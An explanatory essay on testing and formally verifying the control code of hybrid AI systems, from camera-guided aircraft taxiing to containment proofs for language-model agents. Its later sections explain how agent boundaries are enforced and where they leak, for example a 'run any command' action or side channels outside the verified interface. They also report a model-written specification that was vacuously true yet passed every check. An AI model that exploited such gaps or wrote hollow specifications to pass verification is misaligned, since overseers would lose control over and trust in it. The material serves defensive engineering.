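# Testing the control code of AI systems whose learned parts are not understood

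## Designed code, learned components and what certification asks

Many AI systems are hybrid systems, which combine control code with learned components. Programmers write control code to a design, and a colleague can read it and work out what it will do. A learned component, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training instead. The control code, which some engineers call the executive, calls the learned component, checks or uses its output and decides what the system does. Self-driving cars and office assistants that run on language models are both hybrid systems.

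In regulated fields, an AI system with learned parts needs certification before it enters service. An authority must accept, on stated evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have decades of practice in producing this evidence for designed code, but far less for neural networks, whose workings nobody fully understands. They therefore have an incentive to test the control code thoroughly and treat the results as evidence for the whole system. Aviation is a useful case for examining how much those results can show, because its software rules are detailed and its regulators are now extending them to machine learning.

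### An aircraft that taxis by camera

Boeing has developed an experimental system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along the centreline of a runway or taxiway. Its neural network is called TaxiNet, and researchers have used versions of it as a test case since about 2020. He and Schumann's *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* describes a version with the camera on the right wing. In this version, the network estimates the cross-track error and the heading error from each image. The cross-track error is the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's direction and the line. A simple fixed-gain controller turns these into steering commands while the aircraft rolls at a constant low speed.

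"Fixed-gain" means that the controller multiplies each number by a constant and adds the results. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the entire rule for a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Here p is the cross-track error, θ the heading error and φ the steering angle. Anyone who knows school algebra can review this formula. An aircraft two metres off the line and parallel to it gets a steering angle of about 1.5 degrees towards the line. If the same aircraft already points about 3.4 degrees towards the line, the two terms cancel and the wheel stays straight. If a programmer had typed a plus sign in place of the first minus, the aircraft would steer away from the line. A reader would notice the error, and the first test would reveal it.

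*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studied a version of the network that has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 input numbers per image. An engineer can print an exact and complete list of its weights, the constants adjusted by training, but cannot work out from that list what distance the network will report on a wet runway at dusk. Engineers call a learned component opaque when, even with its full contents available, a person cannot work out from them how it will behave, or why.

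Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested Boeing's system in a flight simulator. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Some runs began as much as 8 metres off it, so the team allowed ten seconds to get inside the limit. The aircraft met this condition in 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%. One cause was the aircraft's own shadow, which entered the picture soon after noon on clear days. The team found this by plotting failures against the time of day, comparing images, and then switching shadows off in the simulator, which eliminated the erratic afternoon results. They also reran the failing cases, giving the handwritten controller the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. Every case passed, which showed that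 the controller's human-readable code had not caused the failures.

The two parts and the world they act on form a closed loop, in which each action changes the next input. A steering command, for example, moves the aircraft, which changes the next image. An error in the network therefore does not always make the system fail. He and Schumann compared two networks that misjudged distance in different ways and found that the aircraft taxied satisfactorily with either, because the controller tolerated the errors. But if a network's position estimate is always two metres too far to the right, the rule above will make the aircraft settle two metres to the left of the line, outside Boeing's limit, even though the controller works exactly as designed.

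### Interfaces, contracts and operating domains

An interface is the set of values that may pass between a learned component and the control code, along with their intended meanings. TaxiNet's interface carries only two numbers and their units. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) want an interface to carry much more, including how uncertain a value is, what period it applies to, and what the component returns when it has no usable answer.

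A specification is a precise statement of what a component or system must or must not do, such as Boeing's 1.5-metre requirement. A contract is a specification that states what a component may assume about its inputs and what it then guarantees about its outputs. A contract for the taxiing network might guarantee that, given a daylight image of the runway through a clean lens, the reported distance is within half a metre of the true one. The guarantee is easy to write, but the assumption is hard to write because, as Katz and colleagues point out, a full definition of the permitted inputs would have to cover every arrangement of pixels that looks like a runway. Zheng and colleagues also caution that contracts for learned components record what the outputs should satisfy and do not themselves ensure that the outputs will satisfy it.

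The "daylight" in that contract is part of the operating domain, the conditions under which a system is meant to work and for which its makers claim safety. Ordinary software also has an operating domain, but a learned component can be far more sensitive to it. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that TaxiNet judged heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. The steering rule is the same in both conditions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) therefore defines two domains, one for the whole system and one for its learned part. These can differ. For example, an aircraft might have to taxi at night when its network is fit only for daytime, so something else would have to do the network's job at night.

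### What confidence in ordinary software rests on

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers justify trust in conventional critical systems such as flight controls. They start by identifying hazards, which are circumstances that carry an unacceptable risk of harm, such as a taxiing aircraft leaving the pavement. They change the design to remove each hazard or reduce its effects, and this process produces written requirements for what the system must bring about in the world. They then derive specifications for each part from the requirements and write code to meet those specifications.

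Validation checks that the specification and the system serve the real need, for instance whether 1.5 metres is the right limit for this aircraft on this taxiway. Verification checks the system against its specification, and Bloomfield and Rushby divide it into three tasks. Engineers must show that the specifications carry out the requirements (intent), that the code carries out the specifications (correctness), and that any code beyond what the requirements cover does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). The usual example of such extra code is a mathematics library that was included whole when the program needed only a few trigonometric functions.

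The results go into an assurance case (also called a safety case), which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated safety claim. Narrower claims support this top claim, and they ultimately rest on reviews, proofs, measurements and tests.

Certification cannot rely on testing alone because the tests would take too long. A catastrophic failure in an airliner must be rarer than about one in a billion hours. If a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run as long again without failing is about even. Evidence for a billion hours would therefore require about a billion hours of testing, or some 115,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century.

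Engineers need less testing when they already understand the design, because the tests then serve to confirm that understanding. Bloomfield and Rushby take the case of engineers who, after careful review and analysis, are 95% confident that the software contains no faults. If the software then runs without failure in testing, they can expect about ten times as many further hours without failure. A new aircraft type with a small fleet might need assurance for only 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough, and experience in service then supports each following year. The argument assumes that the future will resemble the past, which engineers have to justify separately.

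### What a trained network lacks

The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, applies only to "traditional" flight software, as He and Schumann note. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain where a trained network falls outside the standard. All three work for aerospace companies that want to certify such networks, so they have no reason to exaggerate the problem.

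Requirements come first in certification. TaxiNet has a good one at the system level. At the component level, the controller has a formula, while the network has a collection of images labelled with the right answers. The network's intended behaviour emerges from training rather than from written "shall" statements. The labels determine what it should report for those images. For all other images they determine it only by resemblance, and no document defines resemblance. For example, no requirement settled whether a runway with a wing's shadow across it is the same sort of picture as a runway without one.

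*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) raised the same difficulty about a module that distinguishes people from other objects in front of a car, because it is hard to say what the module's specification would be. The paper proposed specifying the whole vehicle instead, since "keep a minimum distance from any object" is easy to state without referring to the network. This is sound advice, and the 1.5-metre rule follows it, but it solves only part of the problem. Formal verification also needs a model of the system, which still has to include the network, and a model of the environment, which has to include everything that might appear in front of the camera.

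Certification also asks for a trace from requirement to code. The 0.74 in the steering rule sets how strongly the aircraft turns for each metre of error, and an engineer who changes it can calculate the effect. No one wrote down a purpose for any weight in the network, and Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that direct links between requirements and weights are hard to establish. This makes the innocuity test awkward to apply to a network, because the test covers anything that no requirement called for, which includes every weight taken individually.

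Review is harder for the same reason. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a briefing on the aviation standard for machine learning that the two bodies are drafting, describes conventional design as work "done by humans for humans". People cannot directly understand the design of a trained model. An inspector can examine the training data, the choice of network and the test results, but does not review how training turns the data into behaviour.

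Learned components can still be tested, but the tests provide weaker evidence. Testers of airborne software measure how much of the code their tests have run, because a branch that has never run may hide a fault. In a neural network, every neuron takes some part in every calculation, so a single image can yield 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing. Accuracy on new images is much better evidence, but testers have no understood design for it to confirm. Their position is therefore close to one in which a period of failure-free operation justifies confidence only in another period of the same length.

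Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that a trained model responds consistently to similar inputs, in line with its training data. But its responses come without a stated reason that an engineer could check before relying on them.

Regulators have responded by asking for evidence about the learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), holds that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it, and it wants evidence that the system performs its function safely within a declared operating domain. It calls much of this work learning assurance, meaning planned, systematic activity to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process, so that the component meets its requirements and handles inputs outside its training set. The US Federal Aviation Administration has worked case by case, beginning with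 a small Collins Aerospace network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency worries that the planned joint standard puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished model.

That standard is still a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 on EUROCAE's *WG-114* page. As of August 2025, the draft covered only models that stop learning before they enter service, and only functions up to level C on a scale where level A is the most critical. The industry has no agreed guidance for levels A and B. Bloomfield and Rushby would in any case put less trust in the learned part and more in simpler, conventional guards around it.

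### The same division in a language-model agent

A language model is a neural network that produces text, and an agent is a system that uses one to carry out a task in several steps. The control code sends the model a description of the task and a list of tools, such as a web search, a program runner or an email account. The model returns text that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The control code reads that text, checks the request against the agent's permissions, runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends the record back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or the code reaches its step limit. Like the aircraft's, this loop is closed because the agent's actions can affect its later inputs. For example, an email it sends may bring a reply that it has to handle.

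The agent's loop, tools and permissions are designed code, which can be reviewed and tested like the aircraft's steering rule. But in the aircraft, designed code selects the action based on the network's output, whereas in the agent, the model selects the action and designed code allows or blocks it.

The interface also carries far more than two numbers. The text the model returns may contain an entire program for the agent to run. Control code can easily check that the requested tool is on the list and that a file lies in a permitted folder, but nobody has a formula for checking whether the program does what the user wanted, and the model's scores on standard tests do not show this either. Zheng and colleagues, writing about vehicles and robots that use such models, warn that strong benchmark results for a model do not establish that the complete system behaves correctly, because meaning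 and assumptions can get lost at each boundary between parts.

Still, some claims hold whatever the learned part returns. If the control code holds every outgoing email until a person approves it, and gives the model no other way to send one, no email leaves without approval. If the taxiing controller caps the steering command at ten degrees, the command never exceeds ten degrees, even if shadows affect the network's estimates. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) takes this approach with TaxiNet, analysing the controller and the aircraft's motion without the network and letting the estimates take any value regardless of the true position.

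Nobody can argue in the same way that the aircraft will stay within 1.5 metres of the line, or that the email a tired employee approves is accurate. Certifiers have to determine which claims about a system follow from evidence about its designed part alone, and which also need evidence about the learned part.

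## What testing the control code shows

Engineers test control code in several ways, and each finds a different kind of mistake. Some tests leave out the learned component, some include it, and some deliberately feed the control code bad values.

### Tests with and without the model

A unit test checks one piece of code on its own. Control code normally takes its input from the learned component, so the tester replaces that component with a stand-in, a few lines of code that return whatever values the tester chooses. For the taxiing aircraft, the stand-in might report a position two metres off the line, and the test would check that the controller commands about 1.5 degrees of steering back towards it. For the office agent, the stand-in might return a request to send an email, and the test would check that the code holds the email for approval. These tests are fast and repeatable, and they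 find logic errors such as a wrong sign or a permission check that runs after the action it should have blocked. They provide no evidence about how the network behaves, because the stand-in returns only values the tester thought of.

An integration test connects the real model to the control code and finds mismatches between parts that each passed their own tests. The network may report radians to a controller that expects degrees, or the camera software may supply colours in a different order from the training images. If the network takes 0.3 seconds to process a picture, an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second will have moved 1.5 metres by the time the controller gets the result. Bloomfield and Rushby note that many of the worst recent system failures involved unanticipated interactions among components that each met their requirements.

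Integration tests exercise the model, but only on the inputs the tester supplies. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so, as *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out, a fixed model can give different outputs for identical inputs. A test that passed today may fail tomorrow even if nothing has changed. Testers can record the model's replies and replay them, but the test then no longer exercises the model.

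The third method is fault injection. Bloomfield and Rushby define a fault as a cause, such as a broken part or a design mistake; an error as a wrong value inside the system; and a failure as a departure from what the system should do. Fault injection at the interface deliberately puts wrong values there to test whether the control code catches them before they cause a failure. The tester might send the taxiing controller a position of 400 metres, the same position for ten seconds, or no position at all. An agent's control code might receive half a tool request or a file path outside the permitted folder.

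Suppose the controller limits its steering command with two lines of code. The first sets the command to 10 degrees if it is above 10, and the second sets it to −10 if it is below −10. Computers represent the result of an undefined calculation, such as zero divided by zero, as NaN, for "not a number". Any test of whether NaN is greater or less than a number returns false, so neither line changes a NaN command, and the steering motor receives a command that is not an angle. Fault injection reveals this immediately if the tester thinks to inject NaN. It is much less useful for wrong values that look plausible. If the network outputs a distance of one metre when the true distance is three, the control code cannot detect the error from that number alone.

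### Structural coverage

Testers also need a rule for when to stop. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the rule used in avionics. Engineers write tests from the requirements, then run them with a tool that records which parts of the code ran, known as the structural coverage. Code that never ran points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or a function that nobody intended. Coverage therefore supports the innocuity claim, which is that extra code does no unacceptable harm.

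Avionics rules use three grades of coverage. The table applies them to an agent that sends an email only if a person has approved it *and* the recipient is on a permitted list. The last column shows whether the tests would catch the mistake of typing "or" instead of "and".

| Criterion | What the tests must do | Enough for this rule | Software levels | Exposes the slip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement | Approved and listed | A, B, C | No |
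| Decision (branch) coverage | Make every decision come out both true and false | Approved and listed; neither | A, B | No |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself | Approved and listed; approved only; listed only | A | Yes |

Trying every combination would be stricter still, but a decision with *n* separate inputs has 2ⁿ combinations. Hayhurst and colleagues report that in flight software from five airborne systems, about four-fifths of the logical expressions had a single condition, but a few had 36 or more. With 36 inputs, running every combination at 100 tests a second would take nearly 22 years, while MC/DC needs as few as 37 tests. Their tutorial describes an older edition of the airborne software standard, but the current one, DO-178C, still requires MC/DC for the most critical software, according to Rapita Systems'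 *What is MC/DC?*

Code can be wrong even when tests achieve full coverage. Two tests of the steering cap, with commands of 15 and −15 degrees, achieve MC/DC but miss the NaN problem, because the code to handle NaN was never written and no tool can report missing code as unexecuted. Tests written to match the code will not reveal a requirement that nobody implemented, which is why Hayhurst and colleagues insist that tests, including those of abnormal inputs, come from the requirements.

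### Why coverage loses its meaning on a network

Inference code, the program that runs a trained network, is short. For each layer, it multiplies the incoming numbers by the weights, adds the products and a constant, and usually replaces any negative result with zero. Researchers have for years studied prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes 45 of these networks, each with five inputs, six inner layers of 50 units, five outputs and about 13,000 weights. The same few loops can run all 45. A handful of inputs will execute every line and take every branch. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that a single random input ran all the code in most of the systems they tested.

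The behaviour lies in the weights, which the inference code reads as data. If someone replaced them all with random numbers, the aircraft would get useless advice, but the coverage report would still show 100%.

Treating each unit as a branch instead would create too many cases to test. A unit in these networks is "on" when its weighted sum is positive and "off" otherwise, and each pattern of on and off units reduces the network to a different linear formula. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains that a network with *n* such units can split into as many as 2ⁿ cases. One ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so it has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these can never occur, but no test campaign could cover even a tiny fraction of the rest.

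An ordinary program with 300 if-statements in a row also has up to 2³⁰⁰ paths, so the number of paths alone does not distinguish networks from programs. Engineers still find branch coverage useful for such a program because a programmer wrote each branch for a reason, and a requirement determines what should happen there. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) observe in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that neurons lack the clear meaning that variables have in a program. When a test switches on unit 212, no requirement specifies what that unit should do. The paper also warns that coverage measures borrowed from ordinary software may not correlate with the property under test.

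Inference code still needs testing, but for a narrower purpose, which is to check that the installed network matches the trained one. Engineers train a network on one computer and install it on another, which may store numbers less precisely or round them differently because it adds them in a different order. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) shows how to limit the resulting error. If the trained network is never more than 0.40 metres wrong on a set of test images, and the installed copy never differs from it by more than 0.01 metres on those images, then the copy is never more than 0.41 metres wrong on them. The team, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, works out similar margins for other common measures of error. Meeting these margins is solid evidence that the aircraft carries the network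 the developers evaluated, including any mistakes that network makes.

### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed replacing code coverage with neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The single inputs that ran all the code covered fewer than 10% of the neurons, so the new measure at least showed that there was more to test. Their tool altered images both to raise neuron coverage and to make several networks trained for the same task disagree, since at least one of them is probably wrong when they do. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One driving network correctly steered left when given a picture of a road, but steered right, into the guardrail, when given a slightly darker copy.

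The errors were real, but the tool had two goals, so its success does not show that neuron coverage contributed. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults credited to high coverage were found mainly through the search for adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool a network. High neuron coverage is also easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs achieved nearly 100% coverage, and reports further misbehaviour in unusual cases after that level was reached.

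*DeepXplore* illustrates another weakness with a hypothetical network in which one neuron responds to noses and another to red. The network mistakes a face for a car when both neurons are active, as they would be for a clown. A picture of an ordinary face activates the first neuron and a picture of a red car activates the second, so the two pictures give full coverage of both neurons without revealing the mistake.

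In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether higher neuron coverage went with more successful attacks. They generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks, using attacks they had modified to raise coverage. Of 64 results, 2 showed a strong positive correlation and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. The team advises against generating tests just to raise coverage, though it does not call the measure useless.

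Neural Coverage (2023), one of the most prominent attempts at a better measure, scores a test set by how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found that adding tests can lower the score. For example, two inputs that drive a neuron to +10 and −10 score 100, but adding two that drive it to +5 and −5 lowers the score to 62.5. The measure's designers had proposed ignoring any input that lowers the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling one set of images changed the score by as much as 10.42%.

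Kim and colleagues also object to judging coverage by the number of faults found, since a test set of only odd cases may reveal many faults while leaving ordinary cases untested. That objection weakens the 2020 study, which counted only successful attacks as defects, but it does not give neuron coverage the meaning that branch coverage has. One alternative they review measures how well the tests cover combinations of features in the inputs, and it correlates strongly with fault detection. It shows how thoroughly the tests sample the operating domain, which seems more useful to know than neuron coverage.

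### What perfect control code leaves open

Tests and proofs of control code support a conditional claim: if the model's outputs satisfy some assumption, the system behaves safely. Let A be the assumption, for example that the reported distance is always within half a metre of the true one, and let F be a system failure. Either A holds or it does not, so

P(F) = P(F given A) × P(A) + P(F given not A) × P(not A)

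No probability is greater than one. Replacing P(A) and P(F given not A) by one can only raise the total, which gives a simpler bound:

P(F) ≤ P(F given A) + P(not A)

Better control code reduces the first term, and perfect code makes it zero. The second term depends on the model and the conditions it runs under, so improving the control code does not change it.

Suppose that engineers have proved the control code correct whenever A holds, that A fails once in 10,000 demands, and that the system makes 100 demands an hour. A demand is one occasion on which the control code requests an output and acts on it. The chance that A fails in a given hour is at most 100 × 1/10,000, or 1%, so the proof can only support a claimed failure rate of about one in 100 hours. For a function whose failure would be catastrophic, the target is one in a billion hours, which is ten million times lower. More testing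 of the control code would not lower the 1% bound, because the proof already sets the code's own contribution to zero. To meet the target with this proof, A could fail no more than once in 100 billion demands.

The 1% is an upper bound, and the true rate may be much lower. The taxiing controller tolerated many of its network's errors, and if only one violation of A in a thousand led to a failure, the bound would drop to one failure in 100,000 hours. But that fraction depends on the aircraft, the network and the taxiway together, and it needs its own evidence. Engineers can also choose a looser assumption, such as accuracy within two metres. The network will violate it less often, but the control code must then handle worse inputs, and proving that the code is safe may be impossible. If A allows any output, the second term is zero, and the control code must guarantee safety on its own.

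*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) divides the work for a landing camera in much the same way, into developing the software to the standard required for its hazard level and estimating how often the network fails across its operating domain. The paper's illustrative target for failing to detect the runway is one in 10,000 approaches. This target is modest because conventional subsystems check the network's output and the network never operates the controls directly. The illustrative target for a wrong pitch angle is much stricter, at one in a billion approaches.

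A natural way to shrink the second term is to combine several camera frames. If each position estimate has a typical error (standard deviation) of one metre and the errors are independent, the average of 100 frames has a typical error of 0.10 metres. Suppose instead that the errors in any two frames have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of an average of *n* frames, as a multiple of the error in one frame, is then

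√((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

With ρ = 0.5 and 100 frames, this comes to 0.71 metres. Adding more frames cannot bring it below √0.5, which is also about 0.71.

Camera errors are likely to be correlated because successive frames show nearly the same scene. At ten frames a second, an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second moves only half a metre between frames, so a shadow that misleads the network in one frame will probably mislead it in the next. This correlation also weakens a rule that acts only when three frames in a row agree. If each frame is wrong once in 10,000 times, independently, three wrong frames in a row occur once in a trillion. If a wrong frame is instead followed by another 90% of the time, they occur about once in 12,000. The rule then helps very little, and a calculation that assumed independence would overstate its benefit by a factor of about 80 million.

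### Remote Agent

Reducing the first term to zero is also hard, even when people wrote every line of the code. NASA's Remote Agent autonomously controlled the Deep Space 1 spacecraft during a short experiment in May 1999. One component planned the spacecraft's activities, another diagnosed malfunctions, and a third, the Executive, carried out the plans. The Executive was written by hand in the programming language Lisp. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how NASA checked the Executive's code.

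In 1997, while the software was still in development, the group applied model checking to part of the Executive. A model checker takes a simplified, finite description of a program and examines every state that description can reach, including every order in which its concurrent tasks might run. The group spent about 12 person-weeks reducing some 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line description. Each run of the checker then took at most 20 seconds. The group found five errors this way, which the developers acknowledged they would not have found by testing. Four were concurrency errors, which appear only when tasks interleave in an unexpected order. In one, a task checked whether any new event had arrived and, finding none, went to sleep until the next. If an event arrived between the check and the sleep, the task missed it.

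Over 18 months, the Remote Agent team also found and fixed between 100 and 200 bugs through conventional testing, mostly on simple, fast simulators. More than 300 hours of system-level tests on the flight testbed followed. Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on the morning of 17 May 1999, and by 7 a.m. the next day the Executive had stopped. Two of its tasks were in deadlock, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was the same pattern as in 1997, a gap between a check and a sleep, but in a different part of the code.

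The tests had missed the deadlock because it needed very precise timing, and testers did not control the order in which the tasks ran. Structural coverage would not have exposed the gap either, since a test can run the check and the sleep, with every outcome of every condition, without an event falling between them. Model checking could have found it. After the failure, the Remote Agent team gave Havelund's group the source code and challenged them to find the bug without telling them where it was. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines, others modelled them, and the checker found the deadlock within the weekend.

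The group had not found the deadlock in 1997 because programmers wrote the faulty code after that check ended. The check was also only a trial of the method on one part of the program. Because Remote Agent was an experiment, it did not have to meet NASA's testing standards for flight software. The deadlock did little damage. Ground controllers could disable Remote Agent with a single command, and it completed its remaining objectives that Friday. The team wrote a correction, but the mission decided not to send it to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur.

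## Proving the control code safe for every model output

If engineers assume nothing about the model, the second term of the failure bound is zero, but they have to prove that the control code never produces a forbidden effect, whatever the model returns. Such a proof is the strongest result they can get from the designed part alone.

### Any value at all

A program verifier proves statements about every possible run of a program without running it. Many verifiers have a command called "havoc", which gives a variable an arbitrary value. After a havoc, the proof can use only the variable's type, such as "text" or "whole number", so the result holds for every value of that type.

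Consider an agent that may read files only inside a folder called /work. A verifier can treat the model's reply as a havoc:

```
path := ask_model(history)        -- havoc: any text
file := true_location(path)
if inside(file, "/work")
    then result := read(file)
    else result := "refused"
```

The second line converts the text into the file's actual location on the disk, because one file can have several names. The safety condition is that the program never reads a file outside /work. The verifier splits the proof into two cases. If the test on the third line succeeds, the file is inside /work and the read is permitted. If the test fails, the program reads nothing. These two cases cover every text the model could return. The proof does not refer to the model's training or accuracy, so a developer could swap in a different model without redoing it.

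The proof assumes that `true_location` and `inside` work correctly, that the file does not move between the test and the read, and that the agent has no other way to read files. It also shows only that something bad never happens, so control code that refused every request would pass. Refusing is safe here because leaving a file unread does no harm, but a moving aircraft always needs some steering command, so its designers provide a backup controller.

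### Containment verification

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this reasoning to an agent framework, the reusable control code on which developers build agents. The paper uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Its program declares the model as a procedure with no body, so the proof must hold for any value the model returns.

That value is a typed action. The type lists the kinds of action the framework accepts and the arguments each one takes, such as a file path. For each action, the framework produces a boundary event representing an effect on the outside world, such as reading the file. If it rejects the action, the event represents no effect. The policy is a condition on the state before the step, the action, the event and the state afterwards, so it can depend on history, such as how many steps the agent has taken.

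The proof describes the framework twice, each time as a state machine, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. The abstract machine contains only what matters for safety, such as the files read so far and the number of steps. The concrete machine describes how the framework operates, including bookkeeping such as its history and whether it has halted. It is easier to prove the policy for the abstract machine and then show that the concrete machine "refines" it. To do this, the engineer defines which states and events of the two machines match, then proves three conditions:

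1. The machines start in matching states.
2. Whenever the machines are in matching states and the concrete one takes a step, the abstract one can take a step with the same action and a matching event, and they end in matching states.
3. If that abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the concrete step satisfies the concrete policy.

Suppose the abstract machine counts steps and the concrete machine computes the count from the length of its history. If a programmer forgets to add rejected actions to the history, the two counts differ after the first rejection. The second condition then fails, and Dafny does not accept the proof.

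The soundness theorem applies when an abstract machine obeys its policy for every possible sequence of actions and a concrete machine refines it. Every step of the concrete machine then obeys the concrete policy, no matter what chooses the actions. The proof builds an abstract run with the same actions as any given concrete run. The first condition provides a matching starting state, and the second provides each matching step. Since every abstract run obeys the abstract policy, this one does too, and the third condition then implies that each concrete step obeys the concrete policy.

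### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney tested their method on PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines. A developer lays out an agent as a graph, and each action selects the next node. They verified the framework's main loop for an interface with four kinds of action. Under the policy, the agent reads files only in one workspace folder, calls only tools on an allowed list, and stops after a set number of steps.

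Writing the two machines and the refinement proof by hand takes a lot of expert work, so Moon and Varshney had language models write them and Dafny check them. Dafny rejects a wrong proof, but it can accept a correct proof of the wrong specification. The pipeline therefore hides the framework's code while the model writes the safety condition, so that the condition cannot simply restate what the code does. It then tests that the files pass Dafny's basic checks within 30 seconds, that a copy of the proof with its substance removed fails, and that a copy with a plausible mistake inserted also fails.

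They tried the pipeline on two agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. They made four runs in total, with the code hidden in some and visible in others. Every path through the two graphs passed all three tests, and Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. When they compiled the finished code to Python and fed it a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

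Moon and Varshney report that part of one accepted specification restricted nothing. Their template included a list of tool calls and required every entry to be on the allowed list. The document agent's sensitive step instead added documents to a separate list, which the template lacked. When the model could see the code, it wrote a specification in which the tool-call list never changed. The list stayed empty, so the requirement was "vacuously true", as is any statement about every entry of an empty list. Dafny accepted the proof and all three tests passed, but this part of the policy placed no limit on which documents the agent could read. When the code was hidden, the model used the tool-call list to represent documents, so the requirement was no longer vacuous. Moon and Varshney propose an extra check that each such list can gain an entry.

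### What the guarantee depends on

The theorem covers a deployed agent only if every external effect passes through the verified interface, a condition that Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. If the agent's program has its own network connection, the proof does not cover traffic over that connection. Moon and Varshney recommend also running the agent in a sandbox, an operating-system barrier that restricts what a program can reach. Engineers normally audit sandboxes rather than prove them correct.

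The policy must also capture what its author meant. A rule that confines the agent to /work does not protect a payroll file that someone has saved there. Translating intentions into formal language is difficult for language models too. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a test in which GPT-4o turned descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output was grammatical 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. A model trained for the task reached 34.2%. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but a verifier cannot detect this kind of error because it checks the code against the specification it is given.

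Finally, the trusted base must hold. This is everything that has to be right although the proof does not cover it. For PocketFlow, it comprises:

- the policy itself;
- the definitions of matching states and events;
- the link between modelled events and real effects;
- the code that turns the model's text into typed actions;
- Dafny's verifier and compiler.

The concrete machine also leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware, so the proof would not rule out a deadlock like Remote Agent's. The trusted base excludes the model, its training and its prompts, and a person can review everything it contains. This is a large improvement on having to trust the weights. It is not yet known how well the method scales to frameworks with dozens of kinds of action.

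### Why "run this command" empties the guarantee

The proof guarantees less when the permitted actions are broader. Control code can check the path in a request to read a file. But if a developer adds an action that runs any command the model writes, that single action can read, change, delete and send files, because a command is a program. The proof still holds, but it establishes only that the agent ran its commands through the approved command runner. Moon and Varshney conclude that designers should focus on keeping the interface narrow.

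Control code that checks the text of each command has to work out the effects of everything the command language allows. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) calls this approach inherently brittle. In the paper's system, ELBA, the model writes programs in Haskell, a language in which a program's type shows what kinds of effect it can have. Before a program runs, a type checker rejects it if it has effects outside the policy. For example, a program can open a file only if the developer has supplied a token for the folder that contains it. The model can still write any calculation. The policy holds only if ELBA's trusted code is correct, including Haskell's type checker and the library that defines the tokens.

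### What control code can decide at the boundary

Moon and Varshney call a property boundary-enforceable if it is a condition on actions, their arguments, boundary events and the system's state. The table applies this test to an agent that handles a company's payments.

| Property | What the control code would need | Enforceable at the boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads only the invoices folder | The file's location | Yes |
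| It pays only approved suppliers | The payee's account and a list | Yes |
| It pays at most $500 at a time and $2,000 a week | The amount and a running total | Yes |
| Its advice on suppliers is true | Facts about the suppliers | No |
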